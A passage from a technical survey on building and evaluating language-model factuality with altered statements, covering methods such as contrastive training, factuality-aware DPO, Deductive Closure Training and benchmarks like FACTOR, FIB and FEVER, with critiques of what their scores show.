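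Cao and Wang compared several sources of false summaries. The examples below come from a summary about an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire". The QuestEval scores are for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by the models BART and PEGASUS. QuestEval automatically checks whether the article and the summary give the same answers to questions.

| False summaries | Example | BART | PEGASUS |
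| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 33.09 | 32.50 |
| Summaries of other articles | | 33.18 | 32.64 |
| Entity swaps from the article | "in Bettisfield" | 33.30 | 33.09 |
| Masked regeneration: BART fills in a deleted name without seeing the article | "in a field in South Yorkshire" | 33.32 | 33.09 |
| Regeneration: a summariser reads the article and rewrites everything from the name onwards | "in Nottinghamshire", with a new ending | 33.15 | 33.09 |
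| The summariser's own outputs, if it had low confidence in a name or number | "a former coal mine in Lancashire" | 33.35 | 33.21 |

The summariser's own outputs did best, probably because they contain the errors the model makes. But they beat swaps by only 0.05 points for BART and 0.12 for PEGASUS, and QuestEval correlates only weakly to moderately with the errors people find. Swaps are also the only altered summaries here that don't need a trained model to write them. On longer news summaries, adding swaps to BART's own outputs raised the score from 51.05 to 51.32, the best combination tested.

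The choice of training objective mattered at least as much. Unlikelihood training, an alternative to contrastive learning, uses the loss −Σ log(1 − p(word)) over the false summary. This makes every word in the summary less probable, including the correct words that make up most of a swapped sentence. Contrastive learning scored higher than unlikelihood training in 23 of 28 comparisons that used the same false summaries. With BART and swaps, unlikelihood training scored 32.90 on the BBC summaries, slightly worse than training without false summaries.

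Human raters also compared some of the resulting summaries with those from ordinary training, but they did not rate the models trained on swaps. When the false examples were the model's own outputs, raters judged 31.3% of summaries of BBC articles to be more factual and 7.0% less factual. For the longer news articles, they judged 20.0% of summaries to be more factual, compared with 20.7% when the false examples were summaries of other articles. Part of the benefit on the longer articles evidently comes from contrastive learning itself and doesn't require altered facts.

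### Rejected answers in preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a copy of itself from before training. If p is the current probability of an answer and p₀ is the copy's probability, the margin is:

m = log(p(chosen) / p(rejected)) − log(p₀(chosen) / p₀(rejected))

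The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. If the true and false answers start out equally likely and the true one becomes four times as likely as the false one, m rises from 0 to about 1.39. Because only the ratio of their probabilities matters, training can reduce the loss by making the false answer less likely without making the true one more likely.

Training on preference data can also reward falsehoods, since people sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers when only the preferred one was labeled hallucinated. They also had a language model insert plausible false claims into correct answers to create more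 rejected answers. The final dataset has about 45,000 pairs.

The F-DPO method changes the loss to −log σ(β(m − λ)) when the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not. In standard DPO, the pressure to widen the margin m fades as m grows. With λ = 100, as in the main experiments, F-DPO keeps that pressure close to its maximum until m approaches 100. The table shows hallucination rates for five of the seven models tested.

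| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models, although Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more than it had before training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, offers a check because it needs no judge. On that part, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO but fell to 47.2% with standard DPO. The main experiments vary the label correction, the penalty and the amount of data, but not the inserted errors, so they don't show how much those errors contributed.

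Preference pairs can also come from errors a model makes naturally. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored their factual precision, and paired a more accurate answer with a less accurate one. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out the false statements, so a model trained with DPO can learn to write less instead of writing more accurately. The researchers therefore required the paired answers to differ in length by no more than about 10%. Swapping a date or name largely avoids this problem because it barely changes the length, but adding a whole false claim would make the rejected answer longer and bring the problem back.

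### Learning to follow an altered document

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses entity swaps to make training data with the opposite goal. The work started with 174,640 questions and passages from the existing datasets SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program swapped the answers in the passages, much as Longpre and colleagues had done, and produced 99,094 altered items. In one passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of to Bernadette Soubirous, and the model should follow the passage and answer "Kiyomori".

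Training maximises p(new answer | altered passage, question). This rewards faithfulness to the passage rather than factual accuracy, so it should help when the documents are right and the model's memory is out of date, but not when a document is wrong. The dataset keeps the original passages and answers, so a developer could instead use it to train an error detector by changing the targets.

Ju and colleagues trained no model on the data, so its effect is unknown. They checked the quality of 200 items from SQuAD and confirmed, for example, that the old answer was gone and the new one was present. They did not check whether the passages made sense, and one TriviaQA item places a birth in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another published example, the supposedly altered passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives, although the target answer is Sri Lanka.

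### Deductive Closure Training

All these methods need a label or a target before training starts. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, let the model work out the labels from how statements relate to each other. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it. The method has six steps:

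1. **Collect seeds.** These are claims from a trusted source or claims the model writes itself.
2. **Generate related statements.** The model writes implications (consequences) and contradictions of each seed.
3. **Double-check them.** In this optional step, the model judges whether each relation really holds, and the program discards the failures.
4. **Score every statement.** The model gives the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.
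5. **Choose the labels.** The program picks the most probable set of labels that is logically consistent.
6. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also trains on the others in the form "Verify the following statement", followed by the statement and the word "False".

The method also uses perturbation, since in step 2 the model is prompted to write contradictions that look very similar to the seed. One example in the prompt changes the dates of Cleopatra's reign from 51–30 BC to 51–30 AD.

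#### One seed worked through

Step 5 chooses the set of labels T that maximises:

c(T) × Π p(label | statement)

The product covers every statement. The consistency term c(T) is 0 if the seed is labelled true while one of its implications is labelled false or one of its contradictions is labelled true. Otherwise it is 1.

Suppose the model writes the false seed "Everest was first climbed in 1963" and gives it a 0.6 probability of being true. It then generates the implication "Nobody climbed Everest before 1960", which it gives a probability of 0.3, and the contradiction "Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest in 1953", which it gives 0.8. These probabilities are invented.

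| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Product | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 | No |
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 | Yes |
| True | False | True | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | No |
| True | False | False | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 | No |
| False | True | True | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 | Yes |
| False | True | False | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 | Yes |
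| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 | Yes |
| False | False | False | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 | Yes |

Judging each statement separately gives the third row, which accepts both 1963 and 1953. Among the consistent rows, the seventh has the highest product, 0.224. It labels the seed false, even though the model rated the seed more likely true than false, and the model then trains on the 1953 statement as true.

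The formula compares each statement only with the seed, so it counts the fifth row as consistent, even though Everest can't have been climbed in 1953 if nobody climbed it before 1960.

Under this formula, one faulty inference can also make the program label a true seed false. Suppose the model gives a true seed a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. It then generates an "implication" that doesn't follow, and rightly gives it a probability of only 0.05. Keeping the seed would require labelling that statement true, which reduces the odds to 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.47, so the program would label the seed false.

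Training a model on its own text can improve it under certain conditions. Akyürek and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the method, without the consistency step. For example, suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and at least 80% of the related seeds are correct. Training helps if giving the model a correct seed raises its accuracy on that question above 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%, on average.

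#### Results on CREAK

The researchers tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about named people and things, using Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. In the main experiment, the model generated its own seeds. Accuracies are averages of three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None, prompted with examples | 71.7% |
| Seeds only | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
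| The same without the consistency step | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| The same with the consistency step and double-checking | 83.7% ± 2.2 |

The consistency step made a clear difference. Without it, adding implications and contradictions to the seeds gave a lower average than training on the seeds alone. It is less certain that the generated statements help, because training on the seeds alone was not significantly worse than the best result.

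Double-checking mattered more when the researchers generated statements from the unlabelled test claims. Training on related statements gave 84.5%. Adding unchecked implications and contradictions reduced this to 80.3%, while adding checked ones raised it to 85.5%. However, in a hand-labelled sample of 100 implications and contradictions, double-checking removed 47 of the 74 valid statements along with 20 of the 26 invalid ones.

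CREAK also has pairs of similar claims with opposite labels, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The figures for "both labelled false" below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training | Both labelled true | Both labelled false | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, prompted with examples | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
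| Contradictions only | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

Training on contradictions made the model much less likely to accept both claims in a pair, but also twice as likely to reject both. The model got no more pairs right than one trained on seeds alone. The contradictions may have made it answer "false" more often, and including enough implications labelled true could offset this.

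#### When the seed is wrong

If the seeds come from a trusted source, the program fixes their labels as true and discards any generated statement that conflicts with them. A mistake in a seed then spreads to its consequences. Akyürek and colleagues show how strong this effect is by deliberately inserting false facts in a test called MQuAKE. One such fact associates the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland. The model generated "Chauncey Billups was born in Finland" from this, which is plausible but does not follow. Only 30% of the generated implications in this test were strictly entailed.

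The test questions require the model to combine a false fact with other knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten false facts, the model gave answers consistent with those facts 0.7% of the time. Training on generated implications raised this to 20.0%, and prompting the model to list related background facts before writing the implications raised it to 41.7%.

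## What test scores on altered statements do and do not show

A score on altered statements measures how well a model can tell a known fact from a similar false statement when the test's builder controls the difference between them. A model's ability to write truthfully and a detector's ability to catch real mistakes are separate, though people often treat the score as evidence of one or the other. A high score can also come from recognising how the false statements were written.

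### What inserted errors measure well

Someone who inserts errors into a text knows where they all are and can easily count the ones a detector misses. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, checked their labels this way. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark invented names, dates and citations in text by other models. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them, but such a small sample gives only a rough idea of how many errors Claude missed. The researchers therefore inserted 904 errors into 100 paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

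The builder of an altered statement also knows exactly which words are wrong, whereas people who mark natural errors often disagree about where those errors begin and end. Belikova and Rykov measured this on 154 English texts that several people had marked, comparing each person's marks with those of the majority of the others. The average F1 score was 0.653 for overlapping characters, but only 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly.

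The recorded location of a change is not always the only reasonable answer. Suppose a builder changes one date to produce "The expedition set out in March 1954 and reached the summit in May 1953". A model that marks the second date has found the contradiction, but it gets no credit if the builder changed the first.

### Recognising a falsehood and writing a truth

A model can prefer a true statement to a false one and still write something false when it has to produce the fact itself. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how closely the two abilities are related. Their benchmark, FACTOR, gives a model the beginning of a document and four possible next sentences: the original and three altered versions.

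InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote the alterations. It first listed the words it would change and then wrote the whole sentence, which encouraged small edits. An NLI model removed versions that did not contradict the original, and a small language model removed clumsy ones. The table shows the five types of change and how common each was in a hand-checked sample. In the original sentence, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985 after completing his term in another post.

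| Type of change | Example | Wikipedia | News | Expert answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | He became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | 42.8% | 48.0% | 38.8% |
| Predicate | He "declined the position" | 25.4% | 31.3% | 47.1% |
| Circumstance | 1985 → 1987 | 24.2% | 16.0% | 7.1% |
| Coreference | "his term, he" → "her term, she" | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Link between events | "After" → "Before" | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

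About 98% of the sampled alterations contained a false claim. Between 13% and 16% were internally inconsistent, so a model could reject some of them without knowing the facts. For example, one could say that a couple married in 2010 and then divorced in 2009.

The model does not give a verdict. For each sentence c that could follow the text t, the test calculates:

score(c) = log p(c | t) / number of tokens in c

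The model is right if the original sentence has the highest score of the four, so guessing would give 25%. The best results were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers, all from models released in 2022 or earlier. Letting the models retrieve Wikipedia passages raised the Wikipedia scores.

#### Comparison with free writing

Muhlgay and colleagues then compared FACTOR scores with the factual accuracy of text generated by two models. GPT-J-6B was slightly better than OPT-66B at predicting Wikipedia text, but it had a lower FACTOR score (53.5% against 57.7%). For each model, the researchers chose 100 cases in which it had ranked the original sentence above an altered one and 100 in which it had ranked the altered one higher. They gave the model the text up to the point where the two versions diverged, generated three continuations, and judged whether each one got the fact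 right.

| Share of relevant continuations that were true | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model had preferred the true sentence | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Model had preferred the false sentence | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Average, weighted to match the benchmark | 24.8% | 38.8% |

FACTOR scores partly predicted how factually the models wrote. Both models were much more likely to write a fact correctly if they had picked the true sentence over the altered ones, and the model with the higher score wrote more true statements. But even when the models had picked the true sentence, more than half of their relevant continuations were false.

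The gap between test scores and accuracy in writing makes sense because the test includes only a few wrong answers, while a model that is writing can produce any wrong answer. Suppose the correct year is 1985 and the altered statement uses 1987. A model gives 1985 a probability of 0.10, 1987 a probability of 0.04, and 1984 a probability of 0.20. It passes the test because it gives 1985 a higher probability than 1987. But when it writes, it produces 1985 only 10% of the time if it samples from its probabilities, and it produces 1984 if it always picks the most likely year.

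The percentages in the table also leave out continuations that did not mention the fact, which made up 59.5% of GPT-J's and 54.3% of OPT's. A model can avoid writing a falsehood by changing the subject, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. With only two models, the agreement in ranking could be a coincidence.

The best control is to check text that the model writes about the same facts, counting true, false and missing answers separately. Muhlgay and colleagues regard their test, FACTOR, as complementary to checking free text. FACTOR's builder can choose the facts, including rare ones, whereas free text mostly contains facts that the model tends to generate.

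### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

FactCC learned to catch some natural errors by training on inserted ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined how similar the two kinds of error are by manually classifying both the mistakes in real summaries and the errors made with FactCC's rules.

The natural errors depended heavily on which news source was summarized. In 100 summaries of BBC articles by the model BART, 60% of the errors introduced information that was not in the article. Only 14% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles contained errors, and most of these came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary had all the names right but said that two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital elsewhere after a trip there.

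FactCC's rules rarely attached an event to the wrong participant, and when they did, it was almost always by swapping a pronoun. Goyal and Durrett also had a model paraphrase each correct summary and kept its tenth-best attempt, which was more likely to contain a mistake. Neither method's errors matched the natural ones, and detectors trained on either kind of artificial data did poorly on real summaries.

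Detectors trained on hand-labelled errors from the BBC summaries did not transfer to the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so natural errors are not a complete solution. A detector therefore needs testing on errors from the setting where people will use it.

#### Corrections in a Japanese newspaper

Human writers make yet another mix of errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023.

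| Type of error | Printed → correct | Corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Washington State → Oregon State | 57 |
| Wrong characters with the right sound | Two ways of writing the surname Honda | 23 |
| Number | 30 million yen → 35 million yen | 29 |
| Date | June 2020 → June 2021 | 24 |
| Number of digits | 2 tons → 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Unit or period | Per barrel → per gallon | 11 |
| Other single words | Sales → operating profit | 41 |
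| Whole phrase | Imposed sanctions on Deloitte → criticised KPMG | 30 |
| Grammar | "11th 1st" → 1 November | 4 |

Names (including misspelt ones), dates, numbers and units account for 159 of the 234 corrections, or 68%. Perturbation therefore imitates many newspaper errors. It imitates model errors less closely when it changes characters, the number of digits or the unit. Those three types made up 21% of the newspaper's corrections, but only one of the 620 wrong answers that the researchers classified from two hallucination benchmarks. The comparison is rough, because most of the 620 answers came from a benchmark whose builders had deliberately made a model give wrong answers.

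The researchers then inserted errors of seven common types into other Nikkei articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words. Its F1 score was 52.0% on these articles but 16.9% on 147 real errors. All 147 could be fixed by replacing a word, so complicated phrase-level mistakes don't explain the lower score. Inserted errors were much easier to find than real ones, even when they were of common types.

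The researchers suggest that real errors are harder to detect because they depend more on unstated background knowledge. Another likely reason is that reporters and editors had already caught the obvious ones. Some would be almost impossible to detect from memory, such as the wrong characters in a little-known manager's surname.

Training on inserted errors raised the F1 score of a small model, Qwen3-Swallow-8B, from 10.9% to 36.2% on the inserted errors in the test set. The researchers ran only GPT-5.4 on the real corrections, so it is unknown how much of this improvement would carry over to them.

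#### Combining sources of errors

Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks by whether their errors are natural, synthetic (deliberately created) or semi-natural (made by a model under conditions chosen to cause mistakes, such as difficult user questions). They conclude that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. A builder can use synthetic items to find which types of error a detector misses, and a natural set to estimate how well it will do in practice. Synthetic items may be enough for ranking models, as in HaluCheck, where scores on text correlated strongly with scores on natural errors.

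Weighting the results by how common each type of error is in practice also helps, if the builder knows those shares. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong numbers and 60% of wrong names. It scores 75% on a test with equally many of each, but if four-fifths of real errors are wrong names, the better estimate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%. This corrects for the mix of types but not for real errors being harder to catch, which was the larger problem in the newspaper study.

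### When wording gives away the answer

A model can score well on a fact-checking test without checking any facts if false statements are worded differently from true ones. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, tested this on FEVER by training BERT on the claims without the evidence. It chose the correct label ("supported", "refuted" or "not enough information") 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

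Much of this came from a few phrases. In the training set, 83% of occurrences of "did not" and 90% of "yet to" were in refuted claims. FEVER's annotators had often made claims false by negating them, despite an interface designed to discourage it, and the model had learned to associate negation with refuted claims.

BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it could also have learned some of the answers there. To separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of wording, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a simpler model. One started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random representations and scored 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing did not depend on prior knowledge.

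The problem persisted with a stronger model. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, choosing only between "supported" and "refuted", was right 79.1% of the time from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence. The evidence added only 13 points, so the 92.2% score does not by itself show how well the model compares claims with evidence.

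#### Balancing the wording

Schuster and colleagues built a test in which the claim's wording alone could not help a model predict the label. They started with a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second pair with the same label that stated a conflicting fact. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four items.

| | Evidence says Tim Roth is English | Evidence says Tim Roth is American |
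| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tim Roth is an English actor" | Supported | Refuted |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor" | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a model given only the claim can do no better than chance. NSMN, a leading FEVER system that also uses the evidence, scored 81.8% on the ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.7% on the new test. The drop may overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers started from pairs that NSMN had classified correctly, and the claim's wording had probably helped it with many of them.

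Changing how a model is trained can recover part of the loss. Schuster and colleagues raised BERT's score on the new test from 58.3% to 61.6% by giving more weight to training examples in which a give-away phrase appeared with an unexpected label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of up to 9.8 points from using a claim-only model to identify the bias during training.

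The four-way design measures faithfulness, because half of the evidence is invented. It doesn't work for a factuality test, where "Tim Roth is an American actor" has only one correct label. A builder can instead swap details between two true statements. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Beethoven was born in Bonn" become "Mozart was born in Bonn" and "Beethoven was born in Salzburg". Every name and city appears in one true statement and one false one, so a model can label all four reliably only if it has learned which names and cities belong together.

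A model with no knowledge of the subject, like the one with random word representations, is also worth running. A claim-only model may score well on a factuality test because it has learned the facts, but a model without that knowledge should score close to chance.

#### Rewriting true articles

Style can reveal the label even when no particular phrase does. In *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote false versions of news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh. People had written all the true articles, so a detector trained on this data could succeed by recognising text from a language model.

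To test for this, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite 290 true Russian articles without changing any facts. They also collected 290 false stories that a fact-checking organisation had debunked. The table shows how often two detectors flagged each kind of text as false.

| Russian text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by a language model | 100% | 58.6% |
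| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, written by a language model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

Rewriting made ReMBERT flag every true article. A few accidental mistakes in the rewrites could not explain such a large change. When a language model had written the text, ReMBERT flagged true articles slightly more often than false ones, so its flags were no use for telling them apart. The rewriting also affected mDeBERTa, but it still flagged false articles about 31 percentage points more often than true ones.

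Both detectors separated true from false human-written text well, but their scores may partly reflect differences other than truth. The true items were published news articles and the false ones were stories and claims that had circulated as misinformation, so the two groups also differed in source and tone. In addition, 65 of the false stories had been translated from Kazakh with Google Translate.

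A test on natural misinformation alone would not have exposed the problem, because ReMBERT's macro-F1 score was higher on the real Russian stories (0.819) than on the artificial ones (0.786). Including faithful rewrites did expose it, and they are easy to make. Builders who use a language model to write the false items should have the same model rewrite the true ones, as in LLM-Oasis and MedFabric.

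### When a model prefers probable or copied text

Tests such as FACTOR use the probability a model gives to each statement, but a sentence can be probable because it is fluent, predictable or copied from the prompt, as well as because it is true. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) studied these effects with the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB) in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*.

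Each item in FIB has a news article, a summary that agrees with it and one that does not. Summarisation models produced the inconsistent summaries, and people checked the labels. There are 3,124 pairs for BBC articles, where the models generated new wording for the inconsistent summaries, and 457 pairs for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the models copied sentences from the article.

The main score for a summary s with T tokens is:

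score(s) = [log p(s | article) − log p(s)] / T

Subtracting a summary's average log-probability per token without the article from its average with the article gives a length-normalised form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the article raises the summary's probability. Suppose a false but predictable summary averages −1.5 with the article and −2.5 without it, while a true but unusual one averages −2.0 and −4.0. The false summary is more probable given the article, but the true one scores higher (2.0 against 1.0) because the article raises its probability more.

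#### Swapped details and real mistakes

Tam and colleagues also replaced FIB's false summaries with ones made by FactCC's rules, which swap details or negate a verb. The next table shows how often BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, preferred the consistent reference summary of a BBC article to various alternatives.

| Alternative summary | Average log-probability | Length-normalised PMI |
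| --- | --- | --- |
| False, with a swapped detail or a negation | 97.8% | 75.1% |
| False, written by a summariser | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| True, written by a summariser | 24.3% | 46.2% |

Swapped details look about as difficult as a summariser's real mistakes when scored by PMI, the measure Tam and colleagues emphasise in their main text. BLOOM's average log-probabilities, reported in an appendix, were lower for nearly all the swaps than for the correct summaries, but higher for most of the real mistakes. This is probably because swaps often produce awkward text, which has a low probability whether or not it is true, while a summariser's mistakes are fluent.

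The last row is a useful control because both summaries in each pair are true. Switching from a true alternative to a false one raised BLOOM's preference for the reference summary by 26 points under PMI but only 8 under average log-probability. PMI was therefore much more sensitive to whether the alternative was true.

Results with PMI scoring also varied by type of change. BLOOM scored the correct summary higher in 83.4% of pairs with a negation, 72.1% with a swapped name, 67.6% with a swapped number, 66.5% with a swapped pronoun and 60.0% with a swapped date. With average log-probability, all five figures were above 92%.

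Changing the set of false summaries can move a model from first place to last. When scored by PMI, T0 ranked highest of the 23 models on swaps and negations (89.8%) and lowest on the summarisers' real mistakes (46.6%). Tam and colleagues suggest that T0 did badly on the real mistakes because its training data included BBC summaries, many of which do not agree with their articles.

#### Copied sentences

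By contrast, when the false summary was copied from the article, BLOOM gave the consistent summary the higher PMI score in only 9.2% of pairs, according to the full results (the paper's introduction gives 9.6%). None of the 23 models scored above 18%.

A sentence copied into a summary can become false because it has lost its context. One article reports that a passenger, Oliver Minatel, said a stranger had tried to choke him on a flight. The summary mentions Minatel and then says "the man" kept trying to get out of his seat. In the article "the man" is the stranger, but in the summary he seems to be Minatel.

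BLOOM usually rated copied summaries above reference summaries whether the copied ones were true or false, so its low score does not show that it treated the false ones as true. It rated the reference summary higher in 9.2% of pairs when the copied summary was false and in 10.8% when it was true. The copied text probably rated higher because an article makes its own sentences very predictable.

A fair comparison would therefore use two copied summaries or two reworded ones. Tests based on probabilities should also include true alternatives from the same source as the false ones and report whether the result holds under more than one scoring formula. These models are from 2022 or earlier. Newer ones may behave differently, and the same controls would show whether they do.

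### Errors without a wrong name, date or number

Swapping names, dates and numbers covers only some of the ways a text can be wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their detector, which looks for invented details. Many errors assert a false relation between real things. For example, "Tenzing Norgay and Reinhold Messner climbed Everest together in 1978" is false because the two did not climb it together, although both men climbed Everest and Messner did so in 1978.

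An entity swap might replace Peter Habeler's name with Tenzing's in a true statement that also gives Messner's name and a date. The dataset builder would record Tenzing's name as the error, but a reader who takes that name as correct could just as reasonably say that Messner's name and the date are wrong. For relational errors, marking the whole claim as false is fairer than giving credit only for finding the replaced word.

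Other relational errors name the right people but use the wrong verb, as when FACTOR changes "became" to "declined the position of". Such predicate changes made up a quarter to a half of FACTOR's sampled alterations, so a language model can produce them in large numbers. Changes to the order or cause of events were rare, at 2% to 4%. A test builder who wants to measure these rare changes has to request more of them and report their scores separately, because they barely affect the average score.

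Missing types also limit what a score implies about errors in general. If a test covers a share w of real errors, and a detector catches a share r of those and s of the rest, then:

overall recall = wr + (1 − w)s

The seven types of inserted error in the newspaper study cover 173 of the 234 corrections, a share (w) of 0.74. Even if a detector caught 90% of real errors of those types, its overall recall could be anywhere from 67% to 93%, depending on how many of the other errors it caught.

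A detector may do well on errors outside its training data. Obeso and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.3-70B on labels for names, dates and similar details, then tested it on solutions to maths problems. Its AUROC was 0.875 for distinguishing wrong solutions from right ones, compared with 0.905 for detecting invented details in long answers. This suggests that it had learned something more general about when the model is likely to be wrong. The researchers needed the separate maths test to find this out.

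Omissions are harder to test because there is no false statement to find. "Grover Cleveland was US president from 1885 to 1889" is true, but an account of his presidency that ends there leaves out his second term. Altering sentences already in an answer can't measure omissions. A test builder can instead list the facts that a complete answer needs and count how many appear.

Bad reasoning can also consist entirely of true statements. In "Every mountain above 8,000 metres is in Asia, and Everest is in Asia, so Everest is above 8,000 metres", both premises and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises, since Mount Fuji is also in Asia and is below 8,000 metres. A detector of false claims would correctly find none here. Testing whether a detector catches this error requires labels for whether each step follows from the ones before it.

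## What tests built from entailment do and do not show

A tester can test a model on an abstract claim by checking whether its answers about related statements are consistent. For example, a model that accepts "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" should reject "When driving, it is safe to drink alcohol".

The driving example comes from Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, who tested 12 base models, meaning models trained only to predict text. They turn a model's word probabilities into a probability p for each statement, then calculate how likely a logical rule is to hold if the statements are independent. The rule "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so:

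P(rule holds) = 1 − p(A) × (1 − p(B))

A coin toss for each statement would satisfy the entailment rule 75% of the time, so a model passes an item only if it scores above 0.75. With two premises, the chance level is 0.875. The table shows the share of items passed by the smallest and largest model in each family. The negation test requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to hold.

| Model | One premise | Two premises | Negation |
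| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-270M | 79.7% | 81.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.2% | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 52.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.8% | 76.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.1% | 56.4% | 20.9% |

Larger models did worse on both kinds of implication, but Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that they reason worse. One item requires "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" to be at least as acceptable as "A Golden Retriever is a dog". People usually call a golden retriever a dog, so a model that predicts ordinary writing well may give "dog" a higher probability even if it would classify the "mammal" sentence as true. The negation scores have a similar problem, because a model fails if it gives "dog" a low probability after both "is a" and "is not a". Having the model classify whole statements as true or false would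 test more directly which ones it treats as true.

### Consistent answers can all be false

A model can also pass the implication test by rejecting everything. If it gives both A and B a probability of 0.1, it scores 0.91 on the rule, the same as if it gave both 0.9.

Accepting statements is no safer. All four of these are false:

1. What people eat has no effect on their health.
2. Eating a balanced diet does not improve overall health.
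3. A diet without vitamin C does not cause scurvy.
4. Living on nothing but sugar for a year does no harm to anyone's health.

The first entails the other three, and none of them contradicts another. A model that accepts all four and rejects their negations is logically consistent but wrong about every one. A model that gives every statement and its negation a probability of 0.5 is also coherent, but its probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

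*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) estimates whether a model's world view supports its answers by checking how consistent they are across contexts. This may expose a guess, but a false answer that fits a false world view would still score well. Deductive Closure Training has a similar weakness when a trusted seed text is false.

Measuring factuality therefore requires some statements whose labels have been checked independently. A few of these can be enough to expose a larger mistake. For example, medical evidence that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy refutes the third statement, and therefore also refutes the first, which entails the third.

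### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

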